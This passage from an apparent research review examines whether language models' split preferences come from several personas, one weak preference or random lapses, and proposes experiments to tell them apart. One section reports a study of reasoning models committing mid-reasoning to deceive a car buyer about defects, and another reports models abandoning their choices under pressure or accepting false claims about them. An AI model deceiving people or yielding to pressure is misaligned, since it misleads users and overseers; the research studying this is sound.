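The highest estimates are the least certain. In simulations with a known answer, the method worked well with up to four orderings but less well with five, particularly for the scores in orderings with little weight. It also failed when most choices were coin flips or when there were many very similar orderings. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 is close to the maximum of five, so the true structure could be more complicated than the method allows.

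Eight of the 28 fits produced a single ordering, although the choices in all eight had failed the test for one ordering even with the wording and order held fixed. The clearest case is OLMo 3's answers about half-lives, which had an excess shortfall of 7.7 points. Failing the test is therefore not enough to show that a model has several orderings. Unequal noise, which the researchers' single-ordering models don't allow for, may explain these eight cases.

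The mixture fits also pooled both option orders and all four wordings, including the two that cast the model as a comedian in the joke task. If the comedian and the default Assistant rank the jokes differently, a fit could return two orderings even if the model had only one under each prompt. The shortfall remains when each wording and order is tested separately, but those tests don't show how many orderings a fit to a single condition would return.

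### Orderings in the moral dilemmas

The *Moral Machine* results make the orderings easier to interpret because they can be compared with human answers to the same dilemmas. The researchers found three orderings in the human data. The largest, with 59% of the weight, protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. The second, with 26%, protects high-status people, such as doctors and executives, at the expense of children and pregnant women. The third, with 15%, does not obviously resemble Gemma 4's ordering.

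Gemma 4 31B had only one ordering, which also protects children and pregnant women. Its rank correlation with the largest human ordering was 0.68. Gemma 3 12B's orderings were much harder to interpret. One of them spares pregnant women but sacrifices a child in a stroller, so if the orderings are personas, at least some of them don't have a recognizable moral view.

If the fitted orderings are real, comparing two models by their average rankings could give the wrong impression of how often they would agree in individual runs. Qwen 3.6 and GPT-OSS had similar average rankings, but some of their fitted orderings disagreed. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS had different average rankings but shared some fitted orderings.

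### Several orderings of plain facts

The mixture model also found multiple orderings on the factual tasks, which suggests that it detects more than conflicting values, since a city has only one population. Four of the seven language models had clearly more than one ordering for city populations, and four did for half-lives. Averaged over all seven, the effective number of orderings was 2.4 for the two subjective tasks and 2.3 for the two factual ones.

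Chawla and colleagues attribute the factual orderings to structured confusion, meaning persistent mistakes about particular items. In the DeepSeek-R1 ordering with the most weight, Denver ranks 41st of the 50 cities by population. In two others, with weights of 29% and 12%, it ranks third, nearly level with New York. Denver is the country's 19th largest city. Qwen 2.5 14B was similarly inconsistent about Louisville.

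These results resemble the bicycle example, in which one option's utility varies far more than the others'. A single ordering in which Denver's position is very uncertain might explain much of the pattern. The researchers interpret multiple orderings as plural values in the subjective tasks and as confusion in the factual ones, but the statistical fit is the same in both. A model could also be confused about a moral dilemma, for instance by sometimes overlooking that a pedestrian is crossing against the signal.

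### Does a mixture predict new choices?

A model with more parameters will usually fit the data it was fitted to better, so the researchers tested the mixture on pairs it hadn't seen. They divided the pairs into five groups, fitted the model to four and predicted the choices in the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every group. They compared the mixture with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and one with coin flips.

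The mixture predicted at least as well as both alternatives for most combinations of model and task. It improved predictions most on the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and made little or no difference on jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues say this is because the models had close to one ordering on those two tasks, but their own estimates include 4.86 orderings for OLMo 3 on city populations and 3.12 for Gemma 4 on jokes. The extra orderings seem to have added little predictive power.

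Better prediction on new pairs is still the study's strongest evidence. Random errors in one set of pairs wouldn't help to predict another, so the departures from a single Bradley–Terry ordering must be partly systematic. But the comparison doesn't include a single ordering with a separate variance for each item. For 50 items, that model would need far fewer parameters than five orderings, and it could account for a case like Denver. If the mixture also predicted better than this model, the case for several orderings would be considerably stronger.

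### What the evidence supports

Chawla and colleagues acknowledge two further limitations. Their method can't distinguish a mixture from correlated noise, in which the utilities of several items rise and fall together. For example, if a model's preference for water varies gradually from run to run, its utilities for the kayak and a lakeside cabin might move together. The fit might then divide this continuous variation into one ordering that favors water and another that is indifferent to it, although the model never switches between two personas. The researchers also have no independent evidence that the orderings correspond to anything in the models, and suggest looking for it in the written reasoning or the network's activations.

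The study is good evidence against describing these models' choices with one score per item and equal noise. A researcher therefore can't assume that a 70–30 split always represents the same utility gap, or use that gap to predict the model's choices on other pairs. The evidence that a single model has several orderings is weaker, but it is substantial for the moral dilemmas, where the mixture improved predictions and six of the seven models had more than one ordering.

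This is compatible with the finding that few of the moral choice sets in Wasson and colleagues' experiment fit any mixture exactly. A mixture can predict choices better than one Bradley–Terry ordering even if it doesn't fit them exactly. Chawla and colleagues also pooled wordings and orders, which made a good fit more likely.

Neither study shows that the orderings belong to personas. In the mixture model, each answer comes from a newly drawn ordering, and the fit uses only the total number of wins for each pair. The fit would be the same whether an ordering lasted for a whole conversation or changed with every question.

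## Which experiments can separate a persona mixture from randomness within one persona?

Researchers have to record which answers came from the same run to find out whether a preference ordering lasts for a whole conversation. Tests that use dominated options or look for preference cycles don't show this when every answer comes from a fresh context. Steering a network's activations can change a split without showing what produced it.

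### Asking the same question twice

Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between the kayak and the horse, then asks again later in the same conversation. If one persona with a firm preference answers both times, the two answers always match, even though the persona differs between conversations. Independent 70–30 draws match only 58% of the time, whether they come from a weak preference or from lapses. The experiment can therefore show whether something persists from one answer to the next, but it can't distinguish a weak preference from lapses.

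A real result would probably fall between 58% and 100%, because a persona with a clear preference can still sometimes choose against it. Psychologists have a way to separate changes in preference from such errors. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, describes a person whose true preference stays the same within a block of questions but may change between blocks. The researcher asks the same question twice in each block, with other questions in between, and counts any difference between the two answers as an error, such as misreading the question, forgetting something or pressing the wrong button.

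For a language model, a conversation can take the place of a block. Let p be the share of conversations in which the model truly prefers the kayak, and e the chance of an error in each answer. Then

P(kayak twice) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(kayak, then horse) = P(horse, then kayak) = e(1 − e)

P(horse twice) = pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²

Each row of the table gives a 70–30 split when the researcher looks at single answers.

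| | p | e | Kayak twice | One of each | Horse twice | Answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm personas | 70% | 0% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Two personas that sometimes slip | 75% | 10% | 61% | 18% | 21% | 82% |
| One preference, independent errors | 100% | 30% | 49% | 42% | 9% | 58% |

Pairs of answers determine both p and e, which single answers can't do. About 30 conversations would usually be enough to distinguish a true match rate of 82% from one of 58%. Pairs can also test the model, which predicts that "kayak, then horse" is as common as "horse, then kayak". If one order is much more common, the preference or the error rate must have changed during the conversation. *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020) extends the approach to true preferences that drift over time.

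Birnbaum reports that some people in earlier experiments reversed all 20 of their choices from one block to another. Independent errors would almost never produce such a reversal, so these people had probably changed their true preferences. A language model that switched between two opposed personas would show the same pattern across conversations.

### Why a repeated answer may be a copy

People may have forgotten their first answer by the time they see a question again, but a language model's first answer normally stays in the text it processes, so the model can repeat that answer without having any lasting preference.

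Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how a model's first answer affects its final one when the first stays visible. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city and could then reconsider. When the prompt showed its first answer and gave no new information, it never changed that answer. When the researchers replaced the answer with "xx", it changed in roughly 12% of cases, a rate implied by the averages they report. An experiment that left the first answer visible would therefore have found the perfect agreement that firm personas predict, even though the model's answers varied when the first one was hidden.

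Seeing its earlier answer can also make a model give a different one. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question in 30 fresh contexts and over 30 turns of one conversation. When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o answered 7 about 70% of the time in fresh contexts but gave each digit about 10% of the time within one conversation. On questions about its preferences, the share of its most common answer fell from 89% in fresh contexts to 68% within one conversation. Vo and colleagues treat a stable share as a sign of a genuine preference, but a model could also produce one by copying its first answer. And if a model varies its answers on purpose, a persona that lasts through the conversation could look like independent draws.

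Filler questions don't solve the problem, because the first answer stays in the conversation and the filler itself can influence the second answer. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 answered some repeated questions differently depending on the conversation that came before. This generally happened more often in conversations that stayed on one topic.

### Writing in the first answer

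Researchers can measure the influence of the first answer by writing it themselves. In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even and inserted the wrong answer as the model's own. The model changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw the answer it had really given, so it was not copying blindly. But the model could check which number was even, so this result may not carry over to a choice between a kayak and a horse, which has no correct answer.

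*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested opinions instead of facts. Fifteen models chose the better of two texts and gave reasons, and Wu then spoke to them as if they had chosen the other text. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. When the first reply omitted the reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Models were also more likely to accept the claim when their original preference was weak, so they are especially easy to sway on a pair that splits 70–30.

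The wording of the second question can also change the answer. When Wu correctly stated the models' choices but pressed them to reconsider, the median model gave up its choice 91.4% of the time. A follow-up such as "Are you sure?" could therefore produce reversals that look like random choice.

When answers are single letters, typing in the first answer for the model can't show whether its second answer copies the first or reflects a persona. As Shkolnikov argues, the network's state depends only on the text so far. If that text is identical, the second answer has the same probabilities whether the model sampled the first letter or a researcher typed it.

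The method becomes informative when the first reply contains text besides the choice. A researcher can take a reply from a run that chose the kayak, keep the text before the choice, and change the answer to the horse. The table shows the second answer each explanation predicts.

| Earlier text from a run that chose | Answer shown | If a persona in the text decides | If the model copies |
|---|---|---|---|
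| Kayak | Kayak | Kayak | Kayak |
| Kayak | Horse | Kayak | Horse |
| Horse | Kayak | Horse | Kayak |
| Horse | Horse | Horse | Horse |

The middle rows separate the explanations as long as the earlier text doesn't argue for either option. If it does, the argument alone could influence the model's choices, without any persona.

### Fixing an opening and resampling the rest

A cleaner way to keep the model from copying its first answer is to stop a run before it reaches a choice, duplicate the text so far several times, and continue each duplicate separately. The continuations share an opening, but none contains another's answer.

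Merrill and Srivastava (2026) used this method in *The Point of No Return* to find out when reasoning models become committed to deceiving someone. In one of their five settings, the model is selling a car with defects that it knows about and the buyer doesn't. They cut each chain of reasoning after a given sentence, sampled 50 continuations and recorded the share that ended in deception. They searched for the point where this share first passed 50%, then tested more cut points around the sharpest rise. They counted a sentence as a commitment to deception if it raised the share by more than 30 percentage points, which is about three standard errors with 50 continuations sampled from just before the sentence and 50 from just after it.

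Of the chains that ended in deception, between 16.0% (GPT-OSS-20B) and 58.2% (R1-Distill Qwen-7B) contained such a sentence. On average, the first one came 57% to 67% of the way through the chain, depending on the model. These chains are therefore poorly described as the work of a character that reveals itself in the first few words and determines everything after. But Merrill and Srivastava used only situations in which the model had produced both honest and deceptive runs, and none of the five settings measured a preference between two options, so their figures can't be applied to the kayak and the horse.

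To apply the method to a 70–30 split, let b be the kayak's share among the continuations of one opening. The variance of the answers (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21) then divides into the same two parts as in Sun and Zhang's study:

0.21 = variance of b between openings + average of b × (1 − b)

Differences between openings account for none of the variance in the choice if every opening leads to the kayak in 70% of continuations, and for all of it if each opening fully determines the answer. If the first sentence raises the kayak's probability to 95% in 72% of runs and lowers it to 5% in the other 28%, differences between openings account for about 77% of the variance.

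Measured shares differ by chance even when the openings have no effect. With m continuations per opening, the researcher can correct for this by subtracting the average of b × (1 − b)/(m − 1) from the measured variance of b.

The result has a simple relation to the match rate from asking twice. If s is the proportion of variance that lies between openings, two continuations of the same opening agree with probability

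0.58 + 0.42 × s

The personas that sometimes slip in the earlier table match 82% of the time, which corresponds to an s of 57%.

Under every interpretation, s is zero before the model has written anything and one after it has given its answer, so the researcher has to look at where s rises. If a persona takes hold early, s should rise early, before the text discusses the options. With a weak preference, s might rise only when the model settles on an argument. The researcher therefore has to cut the text before the model reveals its choice. In one of Shkolnikov's experiments, about 87% of the chains of reasoning had stated the eventual answer before the point where he took his measurement. He repeated the measurement after cutting each chain before the first sentence that committed to an answer.

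Even an early rise doesn't prove two personas. A single persona might begin with the cost of feeding a horse in some runs and the cost of storing a kayak in others. Human readers could help tell these cases apart. Merrill and Srivastava showed people excerpts that stopped just before or just after the commitment sentence, and the share that most readers judged deceptive rose from 26.1% to 78.7%. In a preference study, readers could judge whether the decisive sentence reveals a character or only gives an argument.

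### Assigning a persona

Researchers can also put a persona in the prompt and see whether the split disappears. If a model that splits 70–30 always chooses the kayak after reading "You love being on the water", the result fits a mixture in which the prompt has removed the persona that prefers the horse. But a single persona with a weak preference would probably do the same, because the prompt gives it a strong reason to choose the kayak.

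These experiments can measure how much randomness remains after the prompt describes a persona. *Answering the persona, not the person* gave GPT-5-mini 1,000 personas, each based on 31 attributes of a real survey respondent. The model answered 15 questions as each persona, three times per question in separate contexts. On average, stable differences between personas accounted for 82.5% of the variance in its answers and differences between runs for 17.5%. Two answers from the same persona to the same question matched 70.5% of the time.

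Even a detailed description therefore left some randomness. The remaining 17.5% could come from one character with weak preferences or from several more specific characters who all fit the description.

A variance share is also a poor measure of how firmly a persona answers. Differences between runs made up 35.5% of the variance on political interest, the highest share for any question, yet answers to that question were the most consistent, with 92.1% of pairs matching. In the main study, GPT-5-mini had answered "Quite interested" for 88.6% of personas. Because the personas hardly differed, the total variance was small, and a few changes between runs made up a large share of it.

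By contrast, persona explains most of the variance when researchers choose very different personas. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to portray people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, and ran each condition 50 times. Persona explained 92.3% of the variance in the models' answers to a symptom questionnaire, and 6.8% was residual. When other models rated the symptoms from short narratives, the residual was 7.2%.

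The average questionnaire scores for the three personas were 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0 on a 36-point scale. If scores for the same persona vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3, differences between personas would account for about 94% of the variance. If the averages were 16, 18.5 and 21, with the same variation within each persona, they would account for about 32%.

The 6.8% residual includes some differences between language models as well as randomness between runs. The statistical model accounts for a language model scoring higher or lower overall, but not for it interpreting one persona differently from the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the moderate persona an average score of 15.7 and GPT-OSS 120B gave it 22.1, and some of such differences end up in the residual.

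Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, show how much the share of variance explained by persona can depend on what else varies. They simulated a social network whose members ran on different language models, and measured how many comments each member's posts received. With two language models in the network, the persona explained 8.6% of the variance and the language model 10.2%. With four, the figures were 5.6% and 31.7%. These figures are for comments received from others, so they don't contradict the 82.5% for survey answers.

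None of this shows that a model takes on different personas across runs when the prompt assigns none. A model that can write as a horse lover when the prompt describes one doesn't necessarily do so in 30% of ordinary runs, where no description favors that persona from the start.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also ran each model 50 times without a persona. The standard deviation of the questionnaire scores was 0.88 for Claude and 6.28 for DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek's scores vary enough that they could come from different personas, but we can't tell from the standard deviation whether they form separate clusters or vary smoothly around one average.

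Their second experiment, in which the models filled in the questionnaire three times during an 18-turn conversation, gives a hint about persistence. Stable differences between conversations accounted for 5.5% of the variance, and about 2.6% remained unexplained after also accounting for persona, model, prompt and turn. So roughly two thirds of the variation not explained by those four factors lasted for the whole conversation. Lasting personas could produce this result, but so could models that interpret the same description differently, or that copy their earlier questionnaire answers if these stay in the conversation. The figures also combine conversations with and without an assigned persona.

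### Looking for answers that go together

A persona should influence more than one choice. The lakeside cabin in the earlier example goes well with a kayak, so questions on unrelated subjects, such as music, food and ways of settling an argument, are a better test. The researcher can ask each question in a separate copy of the same opening, so that no answer influences another.

Suppose two questions each split 70–30 and the same persona is behind the majority answer to both. The correlation between the answers is

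r = (P(both majority answers) − 0.49) / 0.21

With two firm personas, both majority answers occur together in 70% of runs, and the correlation between the answers (r) is 1. If each persona gives the opposite of its usual answer 10% of the time and the overall split stays 70–30, both majority answers occur together in 61% of runs and r is 0.57. Independent weak preferences and independent lapses both give an r of zero.

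The experiment has to compare answers from the same run with answers from different runs, because a model can be consistent across contexts without a persona. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI models sequences of whole numbers that fit more than one rule. They asked for the next number in one context and the rule in another. The two answers were consistent 67–82% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 8.5–15% if the models had chosen at random among valid answers. The models tended to favor the same rule in both contexts, and because they answered at temperature 0, this agreement can't come from personas that vary between runs.

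Assigned personas show how strongly a character can tie answers together. *Answering the persona, not the person* measured this with the participation ratio, an estimate of how many independent patterns a set of answers contains:

participation ratio = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

Each λ is an eigenvalue of the correlation matrix for the questions and measures how much variation one underlying pattern explains. For 15 unrelated questions, the ratio is 15. If two firm personas disagreed on all 15, it would be 1, or about 2.7 if they answered out of character 10% of the time. Real people's answers gave 9.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash's 5.0 and GPT-5-mini's 5.3. Each question had its own context, so the models' extra consistency must have come from the description the prompts shared. In runs without a description, only the text the model has already written could produce this consistency.

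A correlation alone doesn't show that there are distinct personas. A model's adventurousness, for example, might vary gradually from run to run and affect many answers at once. Counting the majority answers in each run can help distinguish these possibilities. With 20 questions that each split 70–30, independent answers would put most runs between 10 and 18 majority answers. Two personas that favor opposite answers, but depart from them 10% of the time, would produce one cluster around 18 and a smaller one around 2. Gradual variation would also produce runs with counts between those clusters.

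Chawla and colleagues call a language model a "parliament of thoughts", a collection of perspectives whose weighted combination produces each answer. If unrelated answers from the same run were uncorrelated, that would be evidence against perspectives that last through a run. It would not be evidence against the mixture they fitted, because that mixture draws a new ordering for every comparison.

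### Improving one option in small steps

A response curve shows how the split changes as one option gets better, so it can separate a weak preference from independent lapses, which the designs so far can't do.

Suppose the researcher adds cash to either the kayak or the horse. On the weak-preference reading, let $500 be worth exactly as much as the kayak's original advantage. If x is the amount added to the horse, or minus the amount added to the kayak, the log-odds of choosing the kayak are

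0.85 × (1 − x/500)

If the split comes from a mixture of personas, each persona would give up its favorite only for more than $1,500. If it comes from lapses, the model picks either option with equal probability in 60% of runs and otherwise takes the kayak unless the horse comes with more than $750.

| Cash added | Weak preference | Two firm personas | Lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 to the kayak | 99% | 100% | 70% |
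| $1,000 to the kayak | 93% | 70% | 70% |
| $500 to the kayak | 84% | 70% | 70% |
| None | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| $500 to the horse | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| $1,000 to the horse | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| $2,000 to the horse | 7% | 0% | 30% |

*Kayak's share of choices*

The weak preference produces a smooth curve. The two personas produce a plateau at 70%, which ends only when the cash is large enough to change one persona's choice. With lapses, the share stays between 30% and 70%, however much cash the researcher adds. A weak preference and lapses both give 30% when the horse comes with $1,000, so testing a single amount can mislead. Researchers can best detect lapses with the largest amounts in each direction, and a plateau with smaller ones.

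A smooth curve rules out a mixture of a few firm personas, but not a mixture of many. If hundreds of personas each switched at a different amount, their combined curve could match the weak-preference column exactly. A plateau isn't conclusive either, because a model that can't compare a kayak with a horse might also keep splitting 70–30 when either gets slightly better. Resampling from fixed openings would provide further evidence in both cases, since lasting personas would make continuations of the same opening agree.

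The wording has to stay the same at every point on the curve. If half the prompts lead a model to switch at $500 and the other half at $1,500, the pooled results will contain a step that looks like a second persona. Such shifts are plausible. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) used referendum questions and open-ended questions to estimate the highest tax models would accept for a public programme. Letting the models reason before they answered the open-ended question multiplied Claude Haiku's figure by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3.

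A change that looks like an improvement to the researcher may not be one for the model. In one of the referendum scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would pay an estimated $1,620 for a local programme but only $919 for a regional one. *Incoherent Values?* also found that when GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning, there were many cases where it chose a better version of an outcome less often than a worse one. Cash is safer to use because more of it is clearly better, at least if the model treats the money as its own.

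In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, the logit gaps of open-weight models changed steadily as portfolios improved, which fits a smooth curve better than a plateau. The models had no assigned persona, but they answered with one letter and compared options that differed only in risk and return. Sun and Zhang tested 16 diaper prices with 1,000 runs each, enough to reveal a plateau, but they told GPT-4o that it was a shopper, and their aim was to compare readouts.

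### What each design predicts

| Design | Lasting, firm personas | Weak preference in one persona | Independent lapses | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask twice in one conversation | Answers match 100% of the time | 58% | 58% | The model copies or avoids its first answer |
| Fix an opening and resample | Openings soon determine the answer | Openings matter once they contain an argument | Openings don't affect the lapses | An argument can look like a persona |
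| Assign a kayak-loving persona | Split becomes 100–0 | Split moves toward 100–0 | Split stays near 70–30 | The prompt can create a new preference or reduce lapses |
| Ask unrelated questions after the same opening | Correlation of 1 | 0 | 0 | A gradually varying trait |
| Improve one option in steps | Plateau at 70% | Smooth curve | Share stays between 30% and 70% | Many personas, or options the model can't compare |

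In these studies, most of the designs have not been tried on preferences in models without an assigned persona. Vo and colleagues repeated preference questions within a conversation, but the models could see their earlier answers. Kumaran and colleagues hid the first answer but asked about facts. None of the studies resampled a preference from fixed openings in runs without an assigned persona, or measured whether unrelated preferences occur together within such runs. The response curves for portfolios come closest to a direct test, but they cover only one narrow kind of choice.

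### A feasible protocol

A researcher could combine the designs as follows, with one-letter answers at temperature 1 and no truncation.

1. **Find suitable questions.** Test 100 pairs of options on varied subjects, with 50 runs in each order (10,000 calls). Keep 20 pairs that split between 60–40 and 80–20 in both orders.
2. **Create openings.** Have the model write 200 short texts in response to the same prompt, such as a request to introduce itself. Discard any text that mentions the options.
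3. **Ask every question after every opening.** Use separate copies of the opening and ask each question twice in each order (16,000 calls).
4. **Compare the answers.** Check whether two copies of the same opening agree more often than copies of different openings, keeping the order of the options fixed. The 8,000 same-order pairs could detect an effect even if openings explained only about 5% of the variance. Then look for correlations between unrelated questions and for clusters in the number of majority answers.
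5. **Compare with assigned personas.** Ask the same questions under 20 persona prompts, with ten runs in each order (8,000 calls). For each unassigned opening, use the answers to ten questions to find the closest assigned persona, then test whether that persona predicts the answers to the other ten better than the overall splits do.
6. **Measure response curves.** For five of the pairs, test the seven cash amounts in the table with 100 runs in each order (7,000 calls). A measured share of 70% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

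The experiment takes about 41,000 short calls, less than half the number Autenrieth used for the classroom scenarios. If copies of the same opening led to the same choice no more often than copies of different openings did, the openings would not have established a persona that affects these choices. Such a persona could still emerge later in a conversation. The researcher could test for this by repeating the third step with longer openings.
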